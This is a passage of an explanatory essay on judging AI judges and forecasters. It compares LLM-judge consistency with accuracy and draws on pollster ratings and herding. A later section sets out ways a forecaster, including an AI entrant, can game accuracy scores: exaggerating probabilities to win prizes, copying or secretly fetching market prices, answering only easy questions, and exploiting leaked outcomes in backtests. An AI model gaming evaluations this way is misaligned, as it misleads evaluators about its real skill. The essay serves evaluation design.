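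More consistent judges tended to make fewer errors. The rank correlation between inconsistency and error was about 0.80 on LLMBar, which includes wrong answers designed to look appealing, and about 0.88 on questions from *RewardBench 2*. Inconsistency was measured in two ways: how often a verdict depended on the order in which two answers were shown, and how many verdicts would have to change to give a consistent ranking. These measures overlap so much that their nearly identical correlations with error aren't independent confirmation. When the six answers to a question were of similar quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict depended on the order for 25% of the 15 pairs, or an average of 3.75 pairs per question. Each of these pairs requires at least one change, and the average total was 4.08, so cycles (A beats B, B beats C, but C beats A) added very little.

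The judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so general ability could explain much of the correlation, as it could for forecasters. Earlier work on cycles fits this explanation. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo generally produced more cycles when the models it was comparing were closer in quality, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more overall. A judge that can't tell which answer is better will be swayed by irrelevant details, which can differ from pair to pair. But on questions of taste a cycle isn't always a mistake, since *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that human preferences can also be cyclic.

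The figures Norman and colleagues published for 21 judges show a weaker relationship. They measured position bias by how far the share of verdicts for the first position was from 50%. Judges with less of this bias on MT-Bench tended to be more accurate on JudgeBench, with a rank correlation of about 0.61. The correlation may not be higher partly because flips in opposite directions cancel out in this measure. GPT-5.4-mini was only 1.3 percentage points from an even split but was one of the less accurate judges.

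Repeatability is a much worse guide to correctness. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability in the study, 0.992 out of 1, and the lowest share of correct verdicts on JudgeBench, 64.5%. It was also the most biased towards one position, which received about 69% of its verdicts.

Lukassen and colleagues found the same with newer models. They tested eight decision models and seven language models on 439 pairs of answers to user questions. The table shows eight of the 15 judges.

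| Judge | Accuracy | Same verdict on a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 97.0% |
| Jev | 78% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76% | 98.2% |
| Perplexity Decider | 75% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72% | 90.7% |
| Kev | 65% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 95.4% |

Across all 15, the rank correlation between repeatability and accuracy is about 0.02, effectively zero. The accuracy figures are rough, because the labels come from training datasets and some of the rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones. But there is good reason to expect no relationship, because repeatability depends largely on the temperature setting, and changing that setting gives a judge no new information about the answers. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely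 words, but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

The swap test is harder to pass by accident, and newer language models do much better on it. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts changed after a swap than after a plain repeat. The difference was 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older models. It was at most 6 for the 2026 language models, but as high as 24 for decision models.

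A judge that passes the swap test may still be easy to mislead. If it penalizes an angry answer in either position, for example, it will give the same verdict after a swap. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. Tone also biased the 2026 language models.

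A judge that rarely changes its verdict when the answers are swapped on one task may change it often on another. Norman and colleagues found only a small position bias in Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries and found 908 pairs on which the model's verdict depended on the order. In 794 of these, the model favored whichever summary came second.

Some evaluators use reliability statistics from educational testing, but these can describe the answers more than the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending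 on how much the answers varied in quality. Comparing the verdicts with the correct ones revealed more about the judge, which accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

### Does making a judge more consistent make it more accurate?

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reduced contradictions by using the judge's probabilities instead of only its final verdict. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of deserving 4 points out of 5 and a 40% chance of deserving 5, and gives another a 60% chance of 4 and a 40% chance of 3. Reporting the most likely score gives both answers 4, while averaging the scores by probability preserves the difference, giving 4.4 and 3.6. For comparisons, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and *TrustJudge* adds up the probabilities of each verdict and picks the one with the highest total.

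With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of five-answer sets containing a cycle or a contradiction between ties fell from 24.3% to 6.0%. Accuracy, the share of verdicts matching the human-checked labels, changed much less, rising from 78.7% to 81.5%. For the small model Llama-3.2-3B, the share of sets with these inconsistencies fell from 54.7% to 17.8%, and accuracy rose from 72.1% to 78.9%.

Part of the gain in accuracy may come from how Wang and colleagues counted ties. Their baseline recorded a tie whenever the two orders produced different verdicts, and a tie counted as wrong if one answer was better. Breaking those ties at random would also have improved accuracy, because about half of the guesses would have been right.

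In *Judging the Judges*, by contrast, presenting each pair of answers in both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts lowered accuracy on LLMBar by 4 to 13 percentage points, because one answer in each pair was clearly better and some of the discarded verdicts had been correct. Whether requiring consistency appears to help or harm a judge can therefore depend on how the evaluator treats inconsistent verdicts.

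Feng and colleagues had judges write a list of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the answers by 16.1%, probably because the judges stopped changing their standards from one pair to the next. Fixed criteria are useful if they are good, but a judge would also become more consistent by applying a list that rewarded longer answers.

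## How do pollster ratings treat accuracy and agreement?

Pollster ratings score a firm's polls against election results and give no credit for agreeing with other polls. But a pollster can usually reduce its error by moving its published result towards everyone else's, so rating pollsters on accuracy encourages them to herd. Every election eventually has a verified result, unlike many of the cases AI judges work on, and analysts have rated pollsters long enough to debate the side effects.

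### From a missed margin to a rating

A poll's raw error is the difference between the lead it reported and the actual margin. If a poll put the Democrat 6 points ahead and she won by 1, its error is 5 points. FiveThirtyEight's *Pollster Ratings*, the notes to the site's 2016 data, give each firm's average error over its polls from the last three weeks of each campaign. They also give the percentage of races in which the firm picked the winner. That percentage is a poor guide to accuracy because a poll that put the Democrat 1 point ahead when she lost by 1 counts as wrong, while a poll that put her 20 points ahead when she won by 1 counts as right.

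Some races are much harder to poll than others. Polls of presidential primaries since 2000 missed the final margin by 9.3 points on average, according to a figure from Nate Silver quoted in Political Wire. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, found an average miss of 3.3 points across 611 polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 general election campaign. If a rating used only raw error, a firm could improve its score by avoiding primaries.

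FiveThirtyEight's Advanced Plus-Minus score compared a polling firm's error with the errors of other firms in the same races. It also adjusted for the type of election, the time left until the vote, the sample size, the closeness of the race and the number of other pollsters. A negative score meant that the firm did better than average. Leaving the other adjustments aside, a firm that missed by 5 points in a race where its rivals missed by 7 would score −2.

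This adjustment may not isolate skill. Nyhan pointed out in *Why I'm skeptical of Nate Silver's pollster ratings* that nobody assigns pollsters to races at random. A firm that mostly polls races with well-known incumbents may have an easier job in ways the adjustments miss.

A firm with only a few polls may also owe a good score to luck. FiveThirtyEight's Predictive Plus-Minus, which estimates how a firm will do in future elections, therefore gives a short record less weight. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and its usual form is

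predicted score = n/(n + k) × the firm's own score + k/(n + k) × the score expected of similar firms

Here n is the number of polls, and k determines how quickly a firm's own record outweighs the starting assumption. Suppose k is 20 and the expected score is 0. A firm with a score of −2 would get a rating of −0.4 after 5 polls and −1.6 after 80.

FiveThirtyEight expected better scores from transparent firms, meaning those that had signed up to AAPOR's Transparency Initiative or shared their data with the Roper Center, an archive of opinion polls. A new firm that had done either would start with a better rating than one that had done neither. 538's *What are the best pollsters in America?* (2024) gives some evidence for this, reporting that transparent firms were over 3.5 points more accurate than the others in 2000 and still about 1.8 points more accurate in 2022.

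But the difference may come from experience rather than openness. Monmouth University, which had its own poll, criticized an early version of Silver's transparency bonus because the model behind it explained only 3% of the variation in accuracy. Monmouth also found that 70% of the transparent firms had conducted at least ten polls, compared with 19% of the others. The bonus may therefore have rewarded experience and penalized experienced firms that weren't classed as transparent.

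### Two ways of treating a partisan lean

Silver left FiveThirtyEight in 2023 and took his methods to his own site, Silver Bulletin. FiveThirtyEight, by then known as 538, rebuilt its ratings in January 2024 around a measure called POLLSCORE, which averages a firm's error with its bias. Bias here means a firm's net lean towards one party, so misses in opposite directions cancel out.

538 explains the difference with two imaginary pollsters in the 2020 election, which Joe Biden won by 4 points. Pollster A published polls with Biden ahead by 6, 7 and 8 points. Pollster B published two with Biden ahead, by 8 and 12 points, and one with Trump ahead by 2.

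| | Average error | Bias towards Biden | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollster A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pollster B | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Pollster A still does better, but by 1 point instead of 3. (The real POLLSCORE first adjusts error and bias for difficulty, and compares them with what a hypothetical replacement pollster would have achieved in the same races.) 538 counts bias because it wants to average many polls, and averaging a long enough series would mostly cancel Pollster B's errors but not Pollster A's.

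538 then combined POLLSCORE with a transparency score. Each poll could earn up to ten points for disclosures such as the exact wording of its questions. The final rating ran from 0.5 to 3 stars, and only firms in the top 1% for both accuracy and transparency got 3.

Silver Bulletin rates pollsters on their past accuracy and on whether they belong to organizations that promote transparency. It deals with a firm's current lean separately, when it averages polls. If a firm's results are usually 3 points better for Democrats than other firms' results, Silver Bulletin shifts them part of the way back, or almost all the way if the firm polls very often. This correction is based on agreement with other firms rather than accuracy, so a firm that differs because it is right gets the same correction as one that differs because it is wrong. Silver Bulletin has little choice, since nobody knows the election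 result yet, but it reduces the risk of making an accurate firm's results worse by giving highly rated firms more influence over the average that it shifts the others towards.

The two systems favor many of the same firms. According to Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2* (2026), Silver Bulletin's ratings update of January 14, 2026 (dated on its *Models and Forecasts* page) covers more than 500 pollsters and ranks *The Washington Post* first and Marquette second. Two years earlier, 538 gave 3 stars only to the *Post*'s joint poll with ABC News and to the *New York Times*/Siena College poll, and ranked Marquette third.

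The ranks are less precise than they look. When 538 recalculated its ratings 1,000 times, using a random subset of each firm's polls each time, many firms' ranks varied widely. HuffPost's *Rating Pollster Accuracy* quotes Silver as saying in 2010 that most of the time there was no difference between the pollsters he rated.

### Why an accuracy score invites herding

Suppose a pollster has just interviewed 800 people about a close race. The lead in its poll has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is the typical size of the error from the luck of who ended up in the sample. The pollster can also see an average of other firms' polls, with a standard error of 1.5 points. It could publish a blend of the two, with a weight of w on its own result. If the two errors are independent and neither leans towards a party, then

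expected squared error = w² × 3.5² + (1 − w)² × 1.5²

This is lowest when w = 1.5² / (3.5² + 1.5²), or about 0.16. The pollster would therefore minimize its error by publishing a blend of 16% its own result and 84% the average, which has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Its average miss would fall from 2.8 points to 1.1.

Comparing pollsters with their rivals, as a plus-minus score does, doesn't remove the incentive. If the rivals publish honest polls of the same size, they will miss by 2.8 points on average, so the blended poll will score about −1.7. A firm that interviewed nobody and republished the average would miss by 1.2 points and score −1.6.

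The public gains much less from the blended poll than the pollster does. If someone adds the honest result to the average with a weight of 16%, the average's standard error falls from 1.50 points to 1.38. If they add the blended result with the same weight, thinking it is an ordinary poll, the standard error falls only to 1.47. A site that gives highly rated firms more weight would then favor a firm whose polls add almost no new information.

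Real polls don't have independent errors. Pasek and colleagues found that polls overstated the Democrats' margin by 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 points in 2020 and 2.7 points in 2024. Blending can't remove an error that a pollster shares with the others. If the other firms have already herded, their average also contains less evidence than the number of polls suggests, so a pollster that trusts that average will give its own interviews too little weight.

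On his site Votamatic, the political scientist Drew Linzer looked for signs of herding during the 2012 campaign. The polls' average error, which he measured without knowing the election result, fell from 1.5% to 0.9% as the campaign went on. Linzer warned that herding around a wrong value is worse than a lean in one firm's polls. Averaging can partly cancel different firms' leans, but not an error that all the firms have copied.

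Counting bias, as POLLSCORE does, can weaken the incentive to herd. Suppose polls in general lean 2.7 points towards the Democrats, and one firm's method has no lean but a standard error of 3.5 points. The firm would miss by 2.8 points on average if it published its own results and by about 2.7 if it copied the other polls, so a rating based on error alone would slightly favor copying. Over many polls, though, the firm's bias would be close to zero if it published its own results, so its error and bias would average about 1.4, compared with 2.7 if it copied.

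This protection is limited because a firm rarely knows that its own method is the unbiased one. The general lean also changes between elections, so some of a copier's bias would cancel over time. In 2022, for example, polls overstated Republicans by 0.6 points.

Later versions of FiveThirtyEight's ratings explicitly penalized herding. They compared a firm's average distance from earlier polls with the minimum expected from sampling error, and counted any shortfall against the firm. In the example above, an honest poll would differ from the average of the others by about 3 points, and the blended poll by only half a point. FiveThirtyEight's published POLLSCORE data include measures of error, bias and transparency but no separate herding penalty.

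### The price of standing apart

emptywheel's *Male Pollsters Shocked — Shocked!! — When a Woman Pollster Discovers Women Voters* blames Silver for training pollsters to herd over 16 years of ratings. The calculation shows why a rating could have that effect, but pollsters would have reasons to herd without one. Andrei Roman, who runs the polling firm AtlasIntel, explained in Silver Bulletin's *Polling is becoming more of an art than a science* (2025) that "it's easier to be wrong with everyone else". A firm that is wrong alone can lose its reputation and its clients.

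Some firms have the opposite incentive. Patrick Ruffini, a pollster at Echelon Insights, told Silver Bulletin that unusual results attract headlines and occasionally make a pollster look like a genius. A little-known firm may therefore have more to gain than to lose from publishing a surprising poll.

Ann Selzer adjusted her Iowa polling data much less than most pollsters do, and her results were often unusual. Her final poll in 2020 had Trump ahead by 7 points when others showed a much closer race, and he won the state by 8. Silver ranked her firm and the *New York Times*/Siena poll as the top two in his 2024 ratings.

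Days before the 2024 election, Selzer published a poll that put Kamala Harris 3 points ahead in Iowa, but Trump won the state by 13. The 16-point miss was more than four standard errors for a poll of about 800 people, too large to plausibly be sampling error, so something in the method must have failed. Trump sued Selzer over the poll, and Silver Bulletin expected the lawsuit to make other pollsters more nervous about publishing outliers.

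Selzer stopped election polling after 2024, which she said she had already planned. Her two polls show how hard it is to use one result to judge a pollster's independence. Both times she was willing to publish a number that nobody else had found. Her 2020 poll was one of the best that year, and her 2024 poll was one of the worst. If she had moved both towards the other firms' results, readers would have missed a useful warning in 2020 as well as a misleading one in 2024.

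### Too many close polls

Analysts can look for herding before an election by checking whether polls are closer together than chance would produce. In a tied race, the lead in a poll of 800 people has a standard error of √(1/800), or about 3.5 points. Under a normal curve, about 52% of such polls should show a lead of 2.5 points or less for either candidate. If 10% of respondents are undecided or support someone else, the share rises to about 54%. If instead one candidate is really 3 points ahead, it falls to about 38%.

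Silver applied this test just before the 2024 election to 249 polls of the seven swing states that had done at least some of their interviews in October. The median sample was 800 people. Silver calculated that even if every state was exactly tied, about 55% of the polls should have been within 2.5 points of a tie, but 193 of them, or 78%, were. *Nate Silver Pollsters Are Rigging Their Numbers* (2024), on the conservative blog HotAir, quotes his analysis at length.

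*PollWatch 2024, Part XIV* (2024) reports Silver's calculation that if each poll independently had a 55% chance of being this close, the chance of finding at least 193 such polls would be 1 in 9.5 trillion. In Wisconsin, 92% of the polls were within 2.5 points, with odds of 1 in 2.8 million.

Such close agreement can mislead readers about how close the result will be. Political Wire's *There Should Be a Broader Range of Poll Results* (2024) quotes a warning from another analysis published the same week that one candidate could still win all seven states fairly comfortably. Trump won all seven. An error shared by the polls would affect every state at once, and dozens of tied polls would provide little protection against it.

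### Herding or weighting?

Silver's calculation rules out luck as an explanation if the polls behaved like simple random samples. They didn't, because pollsters weight their data, counting some respondents more than others to match the electorate they expect. In *Herding, or judgment?*, Wang (2024) replied on election day that weighting also brings polls closer together and that analysts can easily mistake it for herding.

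Wang simulated an electorate in which 45% of voters lean Democratic, 45% lean Republican and 10% are independent. They vote for the Democrat with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. Raw samples vary partly because some happen to include too many Democrats and others too many Republicans. Weighting each group to its known share removes this variation, leaving only the uncertainty about how people within each group will vote. For a single respondent, the variances are

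without weighting: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
with weighting: 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.106

The standard error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so weighting cuts it by about a third. For a poll of 800 people, it falls from 3.5 points to 2.3. About 72% of polls in a tied race would then be within 2.5 points of a tie, and the chance of at least 193 out of 249 polls being that close would be roughly 1 in 30. That result is still a little surprising, especially since the seven states were unlikely to be exactly tied, but it is far more likely than 1 in 9.5 trillion.

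Wang's example assumes that pollsters know how large each group will be on election day. In practice they have to guess. If most of them expect the electorate to look as it did four years earlier, their polls will agree with each other and share whatever error that assumption causes.

Pasek and colleagues found the same narrowing in real polls. In the last two weeks of the campaign, the standard deviation of swing-state polls around their own state's average was 3.5 points in 2016, 3.3 in 2020 and 2.3 in 2024.

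They then used the order in which polls came out to test for herding. A pollster can copy only polls that have already been published, so if firms were herding, their results should have been closer to the average of other polls from the week before than to the average from the week after. Overall, the two distances did not differ significantly, and only one firm was significantly closer to the earlier polls. With many firms in the comparison, one such result could easily be due to chance.

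The researchers also obtained the individual responses behind several dozen polls and weighted them all the same way, by demographics and 2020 vote. The polls' errors then had about the same spread as under the firms' own weights. The standard deviation of the errors was about 7.5 points without any weights, and 4.8 points with the firms' own weights among polls that had recorded respondents' 2020 votes. Weighting every poll the same way, without regard to other polls' results, could therefore produce the agreement that had looked suspicious.

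This is good evidence that weighting explains most of the narrow spread, but it doesn't rule out herding. If every firm moves its results towards the same stable average, the test may find no difference between the polls before and after each release. Pollsters could also herd through weighting, by trying several reasonable assumptions about who will vote and publishing the result closest to everyone else's. Most members of the AAPOR task force work for organizations that conduct polls, so they had an interest in a reassuring answer.

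For someone reading the polls, whether the errors are independent matters more than why the polls agree. The 2024 polls agreed more with each other than the 2020 polls did and were also more accurate, missing by an average of 3.3 points instead of 5.3. But they still overstated the Democrats' margin by 2.7 points on average, so most of the error ran in one direction, and adding more polls of the same kind wouldn't have removed it.

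### AI forecasters that can see each other's numbers

An AI forecaster that can see its rivals' forecasts has the same reason as a pollster to blend them with its own, and copying a market price is the extreme case. But while a pollster is supposed to report what its own respondents said, a forecaster is supposed to give its best estimate using everything it knows, so moving towards better-informed rivals is honest and often sensible. Its accuracy score then doesn't show how much it worked out for itself.

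Blending in rivals' forecasts may not matter to someone who needs a single forecast and will always have the rivals' numbers available, but it should matter a great deal to someone who wants to combine several forecasters, because an average of blended forecasts contains less evidence than it appears to. Evaluators can avoid the problem by collecting every forecast before showing any to the other forecasters, and scoring those first answers separately from later revisions. Metaculus similarly hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots in its FutureEval series.

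Silver's test doesn't transfer well to AI. A poll's sample size implies a rough minimum for how much honest polls should differ, but AI forecasts have no such minimum. Two excellent forecasters that read the same evidence should give nearly the same probability, and two bad ones with similar training may also agree closely. A herding penalty for being close to the average would penalize both pairs.

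Unlike people who study polls, evaluators of AI can run the same forecaster again under different conditions. Suppose it gives an event 60% when it can't see other forecasts, and 77% when it can see that they average 80%. It has moved 17 of the 20 points towards the others, so its independent estimate has only about 15% of the weight in the final answer. Repeating this comparison over many questions would measure herding directly, instead of inferring it from how closely the forecasts agree. The evaluator would need to give both runs access to the same news, and to repeat each run several times so that random variation isn't mistaken for copying.

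## How can a forecaster game an accuracy score?

A forecaster can game an accuracy score by exaggerating its probabilities to win a prize. It can also do so without stating a dishonest probability, for example by copying a market price or answering only easy questions. A proper scoring rule ensures only that a forecaster gets its best expected score on a given question by reporting what it believes, provided it has to answer and can't affect the outcome.

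Even rescaling a score can break this guarantee. ForecastBench publishes a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √average Brier score), so perfect forecasts get 100 and constant answers of 50% get 50. For a single question, the index depends on the absolute distance between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards answers of 0% or 100%. When a reader raised the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute agreed that the index may not be proper but said this doesn't affect its ranking. The risk seems small in practice, because taking the square root of two averages doesn't change which is lower.

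### One prize for the best score

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the forecaster with the best score wins the whole prize. Nine of them report 0.7. The table shows the tenth forecaster's prospects if the organizer breaks ties at random.

| Tenth forecaster's report | Chance of winning | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10% | 0.2100 |
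| 0.71 | 70% | 0.2101 |
| 0.69 | 30% | 0.2101 |
| 1.00 | 70% | 0.3000 |

Moving the forecast by one percentage point barely lowers expected accuracy and makes the forecaster seven times as likely to win the prize. Even reporting 0.69 triples the chance of winning, because the forecaster no longer shares the prize if the event doesn't happen.

The other nine can do the same, so each has a reason to make a slightly more extreme forecast than the rest. The contest could settle with seven forecasters reporting 100% and three reporting 0%, even though all ten believe the probability is 70%. Each would then win 10% of the time, and none could gain by switching.

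Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modeled forecasters who care about both their own score and beating a rival. They found that these forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1, which can make well-calibrated people look overconfident. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, modeled what his competitors would submit and searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

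*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Landgraf's account and proves that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Such a rule can produce only finitely many results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some dishonest report must do as well as the honest one.

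Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the squared error. These chances always add up to 1. A forecaster's report can't change the other scores, so the only way to improve its chance of winning is to improve its own expected score, which requires honesty. In the example above, reporting 0.71 instead of 0.70 would lower the chance of winning from 10% to 9.999%. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, had earlier used the same subtraction to set payments.

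The drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses. If her Brier score is 0.10 and her nine rivals all score 0.20, she wins only 11% of the time. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding one lottery per question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win, but in this example she would need roughly 7,500 for a 90% chance. An organizer who can afford it could avoid the problem by paying everyone according to their scores, although a single large prize attracts more attention.

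### Betting a whole season on one event

Prizes for rank are especially harmful when many questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a forecaster in September 2024 who has to answer questions about US politics in 2025 without knowing who will win the presidential election. Suppose each party has a 50% chance of winning, and each question has a 90% chance of resolving yes if the first party wins and a 10% chance if the second does.

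| Forecaster | Brier score if the first party wins | Brier score if the second wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, says 50% to everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Assumes the first party wins, says 90% | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The bold forecaster is much worse on average but beats the honest one half the time. If a leaderboard also includes a model that assumes the second party will win, one of the two bold models will finish ahead of the honest one whichever party wins. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted choosing answers to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than to make each one as accurate as possible.

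Adding questions about the same event hardly helps. Metaculus gives the example of asking whether each of 15 countries will confirm cases of a strain of mpox by a certain date. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the 15 questions would provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that no single event affects them all. A forecaster who bets on an outcome with an even chance in each of four periods has a 1 in 16 chance of being right every time.

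They also weren't sure whether language models were using this strategy, because models at the time were too inconsistent to apply one assumption across many questions. The best agents now contradict themselves less, so this is probably less reassuring than it was.

### Repeating the market price

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and entrants to its tournament leaderboard can see a recent price for each. A forecaster with nothing to add can repeat that price. Bastani and colleagues report that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and that its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point.

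*The copier line* tested how much forecasters add to the market's forecast, using 423,396 resolved market forecasts. It subtracted the market's squared error on each question from the forecaster's, so a forecaster who matched the market would score zero. It then resampled the questions 2,000 times for each of 527 forecasters to estimate how much of the average difference could be luck. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 forecasters were clearly worse than the market and none was clearly better.

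Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Both differences are significant without the correction, and leaving it out is reasonable for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis. The evidence that they improve on the market is therefore decent but far from conclusive.

The test was slightly too strict, because it apparently used market prices from the day the forecasts were due, while the prompts showed prices from ten days earlier. Even so, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than a forecaster who copied the older prices.

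ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. Their median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 70.9, so the models' adjustments to it generally made the forecasts worse.

ForecastBench deals with copying in two ways. It has a baseline leaderboard for models that get no market price and no tools, although *The copier line* reports that the institute plans to retire it. On the tournament leaderboard, it scores market questions relative to the market's error. A copier can still outrank most entrants, because subtracting the same amount from everyone's score on a question doesn't change their order. But the adjustment makes it possible to calculate a copier's score, which *The copier line* sensibly recommends marking on the leaderboard. In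 August 2026, the superforecasters were 4.7 points above that score and Cassi's system was 5.7 points above it.

Withholding the market price stops a model from copying it only if the model can't look it up. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment suspects that some tournament entrants fetch live prices just before submitting. A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove this, since a good independent forecast would often be close too.

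### Choosing easy questions

A forecaster can also improve its average score by choosing which questions to answer. If it answers only questions about events with a 5% chance, it can say 5% every time and expect a Brier score of 0.0475. A forecaster that answers only questions about events with a 50% chance can't expect better than 0.25, however skilled it is.

Difficulty adjustment corrects for this by subtracting the market's score on the same questions. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.06 on questions where the market scored 0.05, and another scores 0.17 where the market scored 0.20. Their adjusted scores are 0.01 and −0.03, so the second is better despite a worse raw score.

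ForecastBench's other questions, which it generates from databases, have no market price. For these, the institute assumes that each squared error is the sum of a question effect, a forecaster effect and luck, and estimates the effects together. If one forecaster answered only January's questions and another only June's, the method can compare them through other forecasters who answered both. The institute compared GPT-4.5 with the superforecasters this way because they had answered no questions in common.

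In the institute's simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. But *The copier line* found that the adjustment overcorrects on market questions. When the market's squared error was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. An average forecaster could therefore improve its adjusted score by answering more of the questions that are hard for the market. The superforecasters' mix of questions gave them no such advantage.

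Metaculus instead scores each bot against the others that answered the same question, and ranks bots by the sum of these scores. In its Spring 2026 tournament, FutureSearch's bot had a top-five average but finished 41st because it had answered only 51 questions. Ranking by the sum gives a good forecaster a reason to answer more questions, but it can still gain by skipping those on which it expects to do worse than the others, since a skipped question counts as zero. ForecastBench limits this by requiring models to answer at least 95% of the questions and recording a forecast of 50% for any they leave unanswered.

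Developers can also concentrate on the questions that affect the score most. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark with 50 toss-ups and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. A model that predicts perfectly which rare events will happen but assigns 50% to every toss-up scores 0.125. A model that assigns 5% to every rare event but improves its score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better overall score, about 0.10. A developer who wants a high rank would therefore work on the toss-ups, even if clients care more about the rare disasters.

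### Knowing the outcome already

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often use backtests, in which a model answers questions about past events as if they were still in the future. A model that has already learned the outcomes can score very well without any forecasting skill.

A forecaster can sometimes infer the answer from the question and the date of the test. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer that she didn't, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could yet have confirmed a yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one published dataset were trivial to answer through this kind of inference. Testers can prevent this by using only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by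 the time of the test.

Search tools can also reveal outcomes. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to the period before October 2024 and found a page, dated January, that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. When they searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the results were mostly about US politics, which suggests that the search engine's ranking reflected the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A frozen copy of the web keeps out text added later, but removing the bias in ranking also requires a search method built without later data.

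The outcomes may also be in the model's training data. Developers publish a cutoff date for this data, but the date is approximate. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest leaving a gap of a few months after it or using only events after the model's release.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that the usual check for this kind of leakage, comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff, doesn't work. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, which evaluators take as a sign of leakage. The likely reason is that a model's training data is more informative about the period just after its cutoff than about later ones. They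 also proved that no amount of data on scores alone can separate this legitimate advantage from leakage.

Even a partial memory of the outcome can greatly distort an accuracy score. If leaked information moves a forecast halfway to the outcome, the error halves and the squared error falls by 75%. For example, a forecast of 0.4 for an event that happened has a squared error of 0.36, but moving the forecast to 0.7 lowers it to 0.09.

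Zhang and Stadie propose two better checks. One looks for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, since error should rise gradually if the model isn't recalling outcomes. The other compares the tested model with a second model whose training data ended before any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score is 0.12 on events before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the second model scores 0.18 and 0.21. The later events seem to be harder by 0.03, so the other 0.05 of the tested model's 0.08 increase is probably leakage, and its corrected score for the earlier period is 0.17. This comparison works only if timing would affect both models' forecasts equally without leakage, and a second model that is too weak will exaggerate the leakage.

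With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage among the frontier models they tested. They found no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check, though they could have missed small leaks.

*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) tests models that read central-bank statements to forecast the economy. One test gives a model only a date and asks about an outcome it could know only from later text. Another compares versions of one model with different training cutoffs. These tests have limited precision because a single year has too few varied outcomes to show whether a model remembers individual quarters. Live questions avoid all of these problems, but evaluators must wait for the outcomes.

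### Forecasts that change the outcome

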